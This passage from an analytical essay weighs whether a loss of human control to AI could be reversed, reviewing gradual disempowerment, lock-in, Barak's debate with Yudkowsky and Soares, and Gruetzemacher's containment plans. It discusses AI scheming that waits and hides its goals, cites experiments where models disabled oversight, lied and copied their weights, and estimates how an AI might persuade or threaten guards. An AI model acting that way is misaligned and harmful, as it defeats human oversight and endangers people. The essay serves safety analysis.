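Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the power people kept in one area would be enough to win back what they lost in another. For example, people who lost their wages might vote for higher taxes on AI companies, and the government might regulate AI-made propaganda if it spread.

Economic, political and cultural power can influence one another, but that influence does not inherently favour human interests. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway governments and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise use its profits to lobby for weaker rules, and then make more profit under them.

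If influence is neutral, people can use it to repair a failing system as well as to damage a healthy one. Anti-smoking campaigners, for example, eventually used politics and public opinion against the tobacco companies. Kulveit and colleagues must therefore also claim that the incentives mostly push in the same direction. AI companies want to avoid some kinds of regulation, governments fear falling behind other countries, and some people who have close relationships with AI systems want to reduce the stigma. They expect these incentives to grow stronger as AI becomes more useful. That seems plausible for companies and governments, but people who were losing their jobs would have a strong incentive to push back.

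A remedy can also fix a problem in one system by relying more on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Their main example is redistribution. A hypothetical worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 of it in tax. She loses her job to AI, so the government taxes AI companies and pays her $40,000 a year. She can buy as much as before, but she now depends on the government for her income, and it no longer needs tax from her earnings. She can't put pressure on it by striking or withholding tax, and officials could threaten to stop her payments if she joins a protest.

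Redistribution would protect a worker's income only as long as the government kept serving its citizens. But AI might at the same time weaken the government's reasons to serve them, by replacing taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The worker would then depend on the state for her income, having lost her economic influence over it.

People who depend on the state can still have political power. Many pensioners live largely on state payments, and politicians still court them because they vote. But governments also depend on younger workers, who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, people would have only their votes to protect them.

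The government could give people shares in AI companies instead of an allowance, so that they did not need its goodwill every month. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example is stronger evidence of relative than of absolute disempowerment, since plenty of aristocrats stayed rich. But shareholders also need courts and police to enforce their property rights, so people who owned shares would still depend on the state.

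Other remedies could shift the burden in the same way. A government that protected people from AI propaganda would gain more power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct control over the government would make it more responsive, but also more exposed to whoever was manipulating the voters.

None of this makes redistribution a bad idea, and Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue to support incomes and pay for keeping people involved in important work. They also propose limits on what AI systems may own or decide, but expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that held back alone might become poorer and weaker than its rivals. The researchers still believe people can intervene now, while they have influence.

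### Smaller harms and a final shock

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a disaster, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow route that ends in one. The paper contrasts the "decisive" catastrophes that dominate the debate, in which a superintelligence causes sudden ruin, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms from AI build up and interact. These harms weaken a society's resilience until an event that it might once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

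Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through internet-connected fridges and mirrors, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. Other AI systems start to fail in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

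The earlier harms damage almost everything the adaptive cycle depends on. People no longer share trusted sources, so they cannot agree on what is happening, and governments lack the money and authority to act. The blackout matters so much because society is already weak when it happens. A healthier society might have restored the power and prosecuted the attackers.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Chin (2025) cites in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, is a small precedent for slow changes that lead to a sudden failure. Traders had spent years handing decisions over to fast algorithms. One large sell order then set off a chain of automated selling that wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of US shares. The market rebounded in less than half an hour, so the crash is not evidence of permanent loss. Chin argues that a gradual loss of control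 is hard to prevent at the source, because the capable AI systems that cause it are largely the ones people want.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of how quickly a regional crisis can become global. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, perhaps leaving no healthy societies to send help, much as a global takeover would leave no outsiders. It is a weaker reason to think that survivors could never rebuild. Societies recovered from the pandemic's disruption, and small, isolated communities might suffer less than cities from a collapse of global networks. Kasirzadeh's account, like the account of gradual disempowerment, assumes that progress in AI continues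 without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out.

### What would make the loss permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence they describe "effectively irreversible". They explain why people might lose influence and why particular remedies might fail. To meet the standard that Sienicki and Sienicki set, they would also have to explain why no remedy could ever work.

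In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction and collapse. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, describes his three types, which differ in who wants the dystopia: most of the people in it, only some of them, who enforce it on the rest, or nobody. Gradual disempowerment could produce the type nobody wants, because it results from many separate decisions rather than anyone's plan.

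Ord's category concerns how good or bad the future is, whereas adaptation depends on who has power. People could be powerless without living in a dystopia, for example if AI systems kept them healthy and entertained.

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in more exactly in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long term, quotes their definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was really uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a meaningful chance afterwards. By this definition, a locked-in loss is very unlikely to end, but it still could. Everyone else would be just as stuck if the people in power were able to change course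 but never chose to, a possibility Forethought raises.

In the account of gradual disempowerment, a loss of human power could last mainly because those in power would no longer need people. That would remove a pressure that has helped to correct bad governments. It would make it harder for people to regain influence, but would not actively stop them. Those in charge might also need people again. For example, if a war or a fault disabled the AI systems, somebody would have to grow food and run the power stations. The longer people had gone without training for such work, the less able they would be to do it.

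Enforcement by AI would be a stronger barrier. Forethought describes how a dominant world power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that AGI authority over AI police and soldiers. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy every copy. As the working systems learned and changed, the power could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

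Such a scheme needs someone who wants to set it up, and gradual disempowerment involves no such person. It also needs AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers gave them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build those. If the systems' goals drifted, the constitution might not last. But another AI-run order could then replace it, so people could remain powerless permanently even if no single regime lasted.

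Rivals have often brought down regimes that their own citizens could not remove. If one power ruled the world, no rival would be left to do so. Regimes could also be safe from their rivals under a lasting balance between several powers, if defence was much easier than attack. Forethought thinks that a single dominant power is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AGI, and that countries could also use AI to enforce treaties with no end date. *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, describes rivalry as part of the problem, because countries compete by giving more power to AI. An AI-run rival might defeat an AI-run government and still leave its people powerless. Help would be most likely to come from countries where people still held power, as they would under partial disempowerment.

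A loss of power could end eventually and still be permanent in every sense that mattered to the people who lost it. The economist Robin Hanson objects to the claim that lock-in could last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair point about "forever", but *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years.

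Tyrants also die, but Forethought suggests that AI could end this turnover by extending human lives or by making digital minds that do not age. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate it closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers might also design new generations to approve of them, producing a dystopia that most of its inhabitants wanted. An immortal ruler could still change their mind, but Forethought thinks people might one day be able to make some of their own beliefs permanent. All this depends on technology that does not exist. AI systems in charge would not age in the first place, although people might still retrain or replace them.

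Even brutal and well-armed regimes have fallen, which seems to be evidence against permanent disempowerment. Chin uses Chile's 1973 military coup as an analogy for a sudden loss of control to AI, which Chin describes as hard to prevent and hard to reverse. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent, but he could do little once the armed forces turned against him. The dictatorship lasted 17 years, tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. But Chileans did reverse their loss of control. In 1988 they voted against extending General Augusto Pinochet's rule, and other military commanders accepted the result.

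A regime with AI soldiers might not need those commanders. Forethought argues more generally that constant change in the past does not guarantee that change will continue. Similarly, a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. This comparison shows only that permanence is possible, not that AI would cause it. Forethought is not confident that the events it describes will happen. It expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

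The evidence and arguments so far support "hard to reverse" much better than "impossible to reverse". Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think people would struggle to regain power if AI replaced them almost everywhere. Forethought comes closer to showing how a loss could last indefinitely, but its argument depends on somebody building the necessary technology and using it to prevent change.

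People who lose power to AI might never regain it, even if recovery always remains possible. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of recovering each year (again, an invented figure). If that chance stays the same, they will almost certainly recover within 500 years. But if it shrinks by a tenth every year, as people lose skills and surveillance improves, the chance that they ever recover is only about 10 per cent.

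## The case that visible failures and public resistance would come first

A shrinking chance of recovery would matter only if people had already lost power. Many critics of the extinction argument think people would see trouble much earlier and act on it. Kraus, in Lawfare, lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled. Of the three, this question may matter most for adaptation, because people can respond to small failures while they still have power.

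### Many shots instead of one

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, published quick impressions of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* soon after it came out in 2025. He agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe and that neither good intentions nor the market would make it safe. But he thought Yudkowsky and Soares treated AI as either too weak to be dangerous or too strong to stop.

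Like Collier, Barak expects AI's abilities to grow continuously, though very fast, and he expects different skills to pass human level at different times. In cybersecurity, for example, an AI might first match the best human expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, and then the most capable governments. People would also have AI to help them defend themselves and do safety research. So he expects AI to cause accidents and other harm well before it can kill everyone.

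Yudkowsky replied that however smoothly AI passes from Before to After, what people learned in Before still has to work in After.

One commenter accepted this but asked whether the two situations differ in ways that matter. An American machine usually works in Australia, for instance. But Australian mains voltage is about twice as high as American, so an American hairdryer may burn out there. Manufacturers know about the voltage and can design for it. Another commenter thought AI also has an obvious and important difference, which is that an AI that could confidently take over has a reason to betray people that a weaker AI mostly lacks. It is much less obvious how to design for that.

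Barak took up the story of Bob, the co-worker being tried out as a mock dictator. In practice, he wrote, there would be many generations of Bobs, all doing real work. They would start as interns, become junior and then senior staff, and then manage teams of other Bobs. One might become the actual mayor of a town and later govern a province. For people to get no warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak considers this possible but highly unlikely. He thinks that if humanity fails, it will have had many chances to succeed and missed them all.

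He also put the argument more abstractly. Developers release a sequence of models, M₁, M₂ and so on, each a little more capable than the last and more widely used. Researchers learn from problems A₁ to Aₙ and have to apply the lessons to Aₙ₊₁, which is only slightly harder. His critics thought this hid a change in the kind of problem. In their view, researchers would learn from problems such as users tricking a model into breaking its rules, and then have to apply those lessons to a model that was trying to take over.

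Both descriptions could be right about different steps in the sequence of models. Most new models might resemble the previous one closely enough for the old lessons to apply, until one was able to defeat humanity. One commenter compared the situation to a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. Safety methods that worked on last year's superintelligence might fail on this year's.

Another commenter doubted that failures would grow steadily in size. If AI systems first deleted files, then stole money, then caused blackouts, researchers could learn from each failure before a worse one came. But each new model might instead carry a slightly higher chance of a fatal failure. Progress would still be continuous, but without the mid-sized disasters that Barak expects people to learn from.

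### An AI that waits

A dangerous AI might also hide that it is dangerous. If it could do moderate harm but not take over, it might realise that people would respond to the harm by shutting it down or watching it more closely. It would do better to behave well and pass its goals on to its successors, perhaps by hiding them in the training data it wrote.

One commenter described a simple model of such an AI, in which its estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day and it acts only when the estimate reaches a threshold unknown to people. If the threshold is 23 per cent, everything looks fine for 22 days. The developers might trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18 per cent. They would then probably survive and have a failed takeover to study. But they would need a remedy that still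 worked once the AI's real chance was much higher, and the commenter had no idea what that would be.

Barak replied that this AI cares about nothing except taking over. A Bob who already ran a decent-sized company could use it to get other things he wanted. He would wait only if he identified so strongly with future models that he was content for one of them to take over on his behalf. Several companies would also be making models, each with many copies, so some copies would probably give themselves away. If 500 copies each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so (invented figures), the chance that none did would be below 1 per cent. However, copies of the same model are not independent, because they tend to reason in the same way. If one decides to wait, the others probably will too.

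The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a harder case, in which AI systems above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their intentions, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only schemers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Near X, if they trained a model not to scheme and then saw no scheming, they would have trouble telling whether it had stopped or had become slightly better at hiding it.

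Researchers could try to avoid this by training schemers whose goals conflict with those of other AI systems. Such a schemer would have less reason to wait for a later model to win, and more reason to take a risk or accept a deal. Greenblatt called his example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but thought researchers could learn from current models, even if they learned that the problem was getting worse.

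Greenblatt's example shows that Barak's reply depends on how soon AI systems could take over after learning to hide their intentions. If they could do so soon afterward, researchers would have studied schemers nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. But if they learned to hide years earlier, the last visible failures might be too primitive to teach researchers much. Barak expects hiding to be difficult because current AI systems are not perfect at anything, but an AI might not need to be perfect if people explained its mistakes away.

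Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous. He would have been more hopeful if he had expected several AI systems to scheme against their developers, seize a data centre or win the trust of the company's leaders, and get caught before any could take over the world. But he thought progress would be too fast for any such incidents. He also warned that better test results might mean only that models appear more aligned, since tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others.

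One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming similarly expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero as models get better at recognising tests and developers train away the misbehaviour they see. This would look like progress whether or not anyone had fixed the underlying problem.

Barak thinks a real break could come only from recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains a more capable successor using less computing power. Even this would take time. If the first model took eight months to train and each successor took half as long as the one before, the whole series (8 + 4 + 2 + …) would take 16 months. That is much slower than an overnight takeover, but people would have less and less time to learn from each model, since the fifth would take only two weeks to train.

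In 2025 Barak did not think AI was heading that way. By March 2026, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* on the blog Windows on Theory, he thought progress might be accelerating as developers began using AI to speed up their work. He still expected improving safety methods to take many rounds of experiment, with AI assisting.

### Failures that nobody acts on

Barak also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of making their position immune to evidence, because they could dismiss any success with current AI as belonging to Before. He asked what findings would change his critics' minds. One commenter wanted developers to get known failures close to zero, such as models deleting a whole codebase, lying in their written reasoning or pushing a user into psychosis. The commenter said it would also help to fully explain how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. The commenter thought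 people should succeed at these easier problems before asking for trust on harder ones.

Someone else asked what is the mildest event that gradualists would expect to lead to a pause in AI development. This is a good question for Barak, who argues that failures would be visible but not that they would make anyone stop. He accepts that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

His March 2026 post for Windows on Theory is more encouraging about the models than about everyone else. He wrote that more capable models had also become better aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. He saw no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use models to monitor other models. He called this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far. But if models did start scheming, he wrote, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, because models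 can already tell a lot about their situation.

Barak thought the worst news was that society was not ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready. His examples included biological and cyber threats, economic disruption, protecting democracy, and cooperation between countries. He opposes a pause, partly because he doubts that governments would use the time wisely.

His optimism therefore depends mainly on AI researchers, who can correct a model's faults without waiting for new laws. That optimism is reasonable for faults that a developer can detect and wants to fix, but it is less reassuring when the fault makes the product more profitable, or when the danger comes from how governments and companies use a model that works as intended.

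A failed AI attack might shock people into acting. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that military plans rarely survive contact with the enemy, so an AI's first attack might not work and people could then fight back. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses Marcus's argument in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that people would suddenly unite and act ruthlessly. He thinks anyone who expects every data centre to shut down at the first sign of trouble has not been paying attention to the world in 2025.

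Marcus also makes a statistical objection. The AI in the book's story has to build biological weapons, blackmail people and avoid detection, and he argues that such a chain of unlikely events is very unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that the AI would try many routes and keep others in reserve. If a plan has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, it has about a 3 per cent chance of working. But an AI that could try 20 such plans independently would have a 47 per cent chance that at least one worked.

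That answers Marcus's objection but supports Barak's argument. An AI that needed 20 attempts would probably fail several times first, and people would have a chance to notice each failure. The AI would be much more dangerous if its failures looked like something else, such as an ordinary crime or a software fault.

### Adoption at the speed of institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think people are unlikely to lose control of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

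The argument depends on a distinction between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use the products. A laboratory can improve its methods suddenly, but the improvement affects society only after companies have built something useful with it and people have changed how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit.

The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. There are good reasons for this caution. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had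 already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

Elsewhere, habits and organisations slow adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity also spread slowly, and it did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from electric power only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

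If AI spreads in this way, people have decades to adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They also expect regulators to learn from failures, as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010 by introducing circuit breakers that pause trading. They therefore recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, along with research to reduce uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

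Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2025 they judged that AI's effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Organisations can evidently adopt AI quickly when they can easily test the results and need few outsiders to agree. AI companies fit this description well, which is unfortunate because their work affects how soon more powerful AI arrives.

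The speed limits also apply only to AI that people choose to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so they do not consider the pace of invention directly relevant. But the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story steals a copy of itself, so it does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Barak offers a partial answer. An AI that does not already run a power grid could try to hack into it, but he expects a lot of friction when an AI tries to turn intelligence into power.

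Slow adoption is a better answer to gradual disempowerment, which happens through the decisions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It would give people more time to notice what they were losing, but it might not change the outcome, because a company that takes 30 years to hand over its work can still hand over all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to tasks that AI cannot yet do, including some that do not exist today, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such tasks would last. Mowshowitz reports a view that the book's story makes it too hard for its AI to take control, since in the real world people would probably put it in charge themselves.

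Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to predict what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. They also say they are describing the median outcome, not every possible one. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

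### Resistance before the loss

People might turn against AI even before it fails. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for modelling only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenarios, job losses weaken workers, which makes further automation easier. He thinks they leave out the opposite feedback, in which job losses anger workers and the anger slows automation, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

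This criticism is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that voters might tax AI companies and crowds might protest. They expect these responses to fail because AI would also weaken the voters and strengthen the police. Jedlička's better point is that they say little about how people would organise, or what would happen if people did so early.

Jedlička starts from the idea that people act on what they believe about a situation, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs could likewise strike before it had taken many. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won some limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may be better at organising than earlier ones, because many of them are highly skilled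 professionals.

Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Predicting an AI takeover could then help prevent it. Barak's argument requires AI to do visible harm before people can learn from it, but on Jedlička's account they only have to expect the harm.

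Fear could also mobilise people who support AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", including workers and companies whose income depends on AI, in conflict with groups that have lost their jobs or their autonomy. People who feel their freedom is threatened often try to win it back, but those who have grown attached to an AI companion, perhaps since childhood, may defend it.

Countries would probably also respond differently from one another. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the US government has relied largely on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI would spread uniformly enough to disempower everyone in the same way. These differences could leave room for adaptation, because a country that kept people in charge could help those that had not. That help would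 be less useful if the countries that restricted AI also fell behind militarily.

The paper's historical examples are better evidence that people resist new technology than that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also accepts that suppressing a revolt might leave a government stronger, which could delay change for decades or fix a society's path permanently.

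He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected themselves in time, but that does not guarantee they would do so with AI more intelligent than people. He thinks people could permanently lose control even if they lived peacefully with AI. If his argument is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the alternative might be a violent conflict that people lose.

### Removing AI from power while people still can

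A protest is more likely to succeed if it demands something a government can do. Bernardi and colleagues suggest several such measures to go with their limits on automation. Regulators could require trials like those for new medicines before an AI took on a high-stakes job. A US bill proposed in 2023 aimed to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. Auditors could check an AI's important decisions before anyone acted on them, and other experts could try to fool the auditors to test the checks.

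Problems would still get through, but whistleblower protection laws would make it safer for employees to report them. Organisations could also share their reports, so that a hundred hospitals would see a pattern where a single hospital might see only one strange decision.

Their final remedy, removing a harmful AI from its role, could be difficult even if nothing resisted it. Suppose an AI ran a regional electricity company and kept cutting off poorer districts to save money. A government agency would need evidence that the AI was responsible, the legal power to remove it, and someone else able to run the company. Bernardi and colleagues point out that reliance on AI can compound, because people who can no longer check its work may need other AI systems to audit it. After 20 years, the last human manager might have retired, and the agency might be relying on one AI to assess whether to remove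 another.

So the timing of action matters a great deal. Bernardi and colleagues use the labour market to illustrate how a harm left unchecked even briefly could become permanent. A government might manage the early stages of automation with retraining and benefits, but would find it much harder to deal with mass discontent, a weak economy and the unrest that followed.

People in one place can also lose power in a way that is hard to reverse, even if people elsewhere keep theirs. Barak made this point when he asked what counts as a takeover. He thought taking over the United States would surely count, and taking over North Korea might too. A hostile regime already rules North Korea, and most other governments would rather live with it than risk a nuclear war. An AI that controlled a small nuclear state might be equally safe from outside intervention, which could leave the people there unable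 to regain power.

### Why earlier rulers gave way

Black South Africans did regain power after losing it almost completely. White governments had taken most of their land, and for most of the apartheid era they could not vote in national elections. But the country's mines, factories and farms could not run without them. After a wave of strikes in Durban in 1973, the government legalised Black trade unions in 1979, partly hoping to control them, but the unions grew into a mass movement. In 1987, roughly 300,000 mineworkers stopped work for three weeks. The mining companies dismissed tens of thousands of them and did not give in on pay, but they could not dismiss everyone. In 1994 all adults could vote, and Nelson Mandela became president.

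The strikes were not the only cause. Foreign banks stopped lending to South Africa in 1985, and other countries imposed sanctions. The end of the Cold War made white voters less afraid of Mandela's party, and in 1992 more than two thirds of them supported negotiations. But the same result is hard to imagine if machines had dug the gold and patrolled the townships. Mine owners could have dismissed all 300,000 strikers at little cost. Foreign pressure might still have helped, but only because people outside South Africa had power of their own.

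Rulers sometimes make concessions to people they hardly depend on. Māori lost most of their land in New Zealand during the 19th century, through war, confiscation and often unfair purchases. By the 1970s they were a small minority who could not have halted the economy. They marched, went to court and appealed to the Treaty of Waitangi, which many of their chiefs had signed with the British Crown in 1840. In 1975 parliament set up a tribunal to hear their complaints, and ten years later it allowed the tribunal to examine those going back to 1840. Since the 1990s, governments have apologised, returned some land and paid some compensation, though this amounts to only a small fraction of what Māori lost.

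A people can regain power through means other than others' dependence on their labour. Māori could also vote and appeal to laws and moral beliefs that other New Zealanders shared. People who had lost power to AI might make a similar appeal if humans who sympathised with them still ran the government. If AI systems ran it, the appeal would work only if developers had already aligned those systems well enough to care about human claims. Māori also regained influence within a state that others still govern, and humanity would need much more than that to control its own future.

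Some people in the AI industry have the kind of leverage that South African miners had. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked the US government to help pace AI progress. They could also strike, and their employers still need them. A strike by a few hundred leading researchers might delay a new model by months, but would achieve less each year as AI took over more of their research.

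## The case that preparation can keep a loss of control recoverable

The AI company employees who asked for slower progress may have little leverage left in ten years. But if engineers fitted data centres today with switches that only a person could work, those switches might still stop the machines long after a strike had stopped being effective. Several research institutes plan for a loss of control because they think people's chances of recovering from one depend partly on what people build beforehand.

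The usual definition of a loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses, allows for recovery because it covers cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". In Bostrom's terms, a loss of control would be endurable if people could still reverse it, but might be terminal if they never could.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even extinction is plausible. The report gives no probability, but it describes three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a position that gave them the opportunity.

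Most of the evidence about what models can do comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. In February 2026 the report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of a loss of control. Some of that evidence was soon out of date, because by the end of the year AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

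Governments and companies have the most influence over the third condition because they decide which systems may run a power grid, open a bank account or execute code. The report suggests that managing the risk could take a lot of preparation, even though nobody knows when it will arise or what form it will take.

### Planning for the costly case

AI safety research is mostly about preventing a loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for what people would do after one. No response plan would help if regaining control were impossible, so he wants people to identify such cases early and prevent them. If regaining control were possible but extremely costly, people would need to know beforehand who could shut down what, and on whose orders.

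He divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against people's attempts to stop it. An accidental loss of control happens without any system trying to escape. For example, AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone could follow, or people might rely on AI for so long that they could no longer manage without it.

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those on stock exchanges. Nuclear reactors similarly shut down when readings leave the safe range. Breaking the chain of events usually solves the problem, so the system can restart once people have checked it. A pause would not stop an adversary, so for that case he borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Officials would begin with narrow measures and move to harsher ones, each needing approval at a higher level.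 They would keep every measure in place until they were sure the AI could no longer act freely.

The table shows his three classes of response, which depend on how much infrastructure people would have to restrict.

| Class | What people restrict | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic cut-offs; steps that need human approval | Closer monitoring; isolating the system |
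| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the internet, robots | A national regulator orders emergency shutdowns | Countries act together to deny the AI networks and computing power |
| 2 | Essential services, including electricity | Several countries shut systems down together and separate shared infrastructure | Governments shut down power and industry, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

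People would move up a class only when the harm from the incident roughly matched the harm the stronger response would do.

These measures are all forms of containment, which stops the AI from operating freely but may leave it intact. People would then have to neutralise it before turning everything back on, or they would face the same problem again. The computer worm Conficker, for example, survived containment. It infected millions of computers from late 2008, and in 2009 a group of companies and researchers largely cut it off from anyone who might have sent it instructions, but it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years later. Unlike Conficker, which could not learn, a capable AI could use that time to work out how the defenders had beaten it.

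Recovery comes last, and Gruetzemacher would judge it by more than how soon services returned. If one company or general ended up in control of everything, services might return quickly while most people lost their say in what happened next.

The scheme suits fast accidents better than slow ones. Gruetzemacher counts gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, but a circuit breaker trips when something measurable changes too quickly. If a country handed its civil service to AI over 30 years, the change might never be fast enough to trip the breaker. Even if it were, switching the AI off would not bring back officials who knew how to do the work.

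### From impossible to extremely costly

Gruetzemacher's central claim is that hardening infrastructure in advance can, in some cases, make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible. This approach would rely on limits that no amount of intelligence removes, so people would not have to outsmart a superintelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, computation and information theory.

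Encryption is a simple example. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tested a trillion trillion of them every second would need about 11 million years to test them all, however intelligent the AI running on it. The AI might still find a flaw in the cipher or trick somebody into revealing the key, so the limit protects people only if they also prevent those attacks.

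Gruetzemacher suggests that robots' hardware could require regular authorisation from a facility under human control. An AI that seized a million robots would then lose them when the authorisation ran out. Power stations could keep a physical means of shutdown that nobody could override through a computer, and restarting them could require two people on site. He would also regulate equipment for engineering pathogens, since many accounts of an AI takeover depend on it.

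An AI facing such barriers would have to try less certain routes, such as persuading people. Suppose it had a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one guard and needed four guards to open a site. If each guard decided independently, it would succeed about 0.8 per cent of the time. If it could try the same thing at 100 sites, its chance of getting into at least one would be about 56 per cent. But it would fail at most of them, and a single guard who reported the attempt could give it away. (A threat against all the guards' families at once would make their decisions much less independent.)

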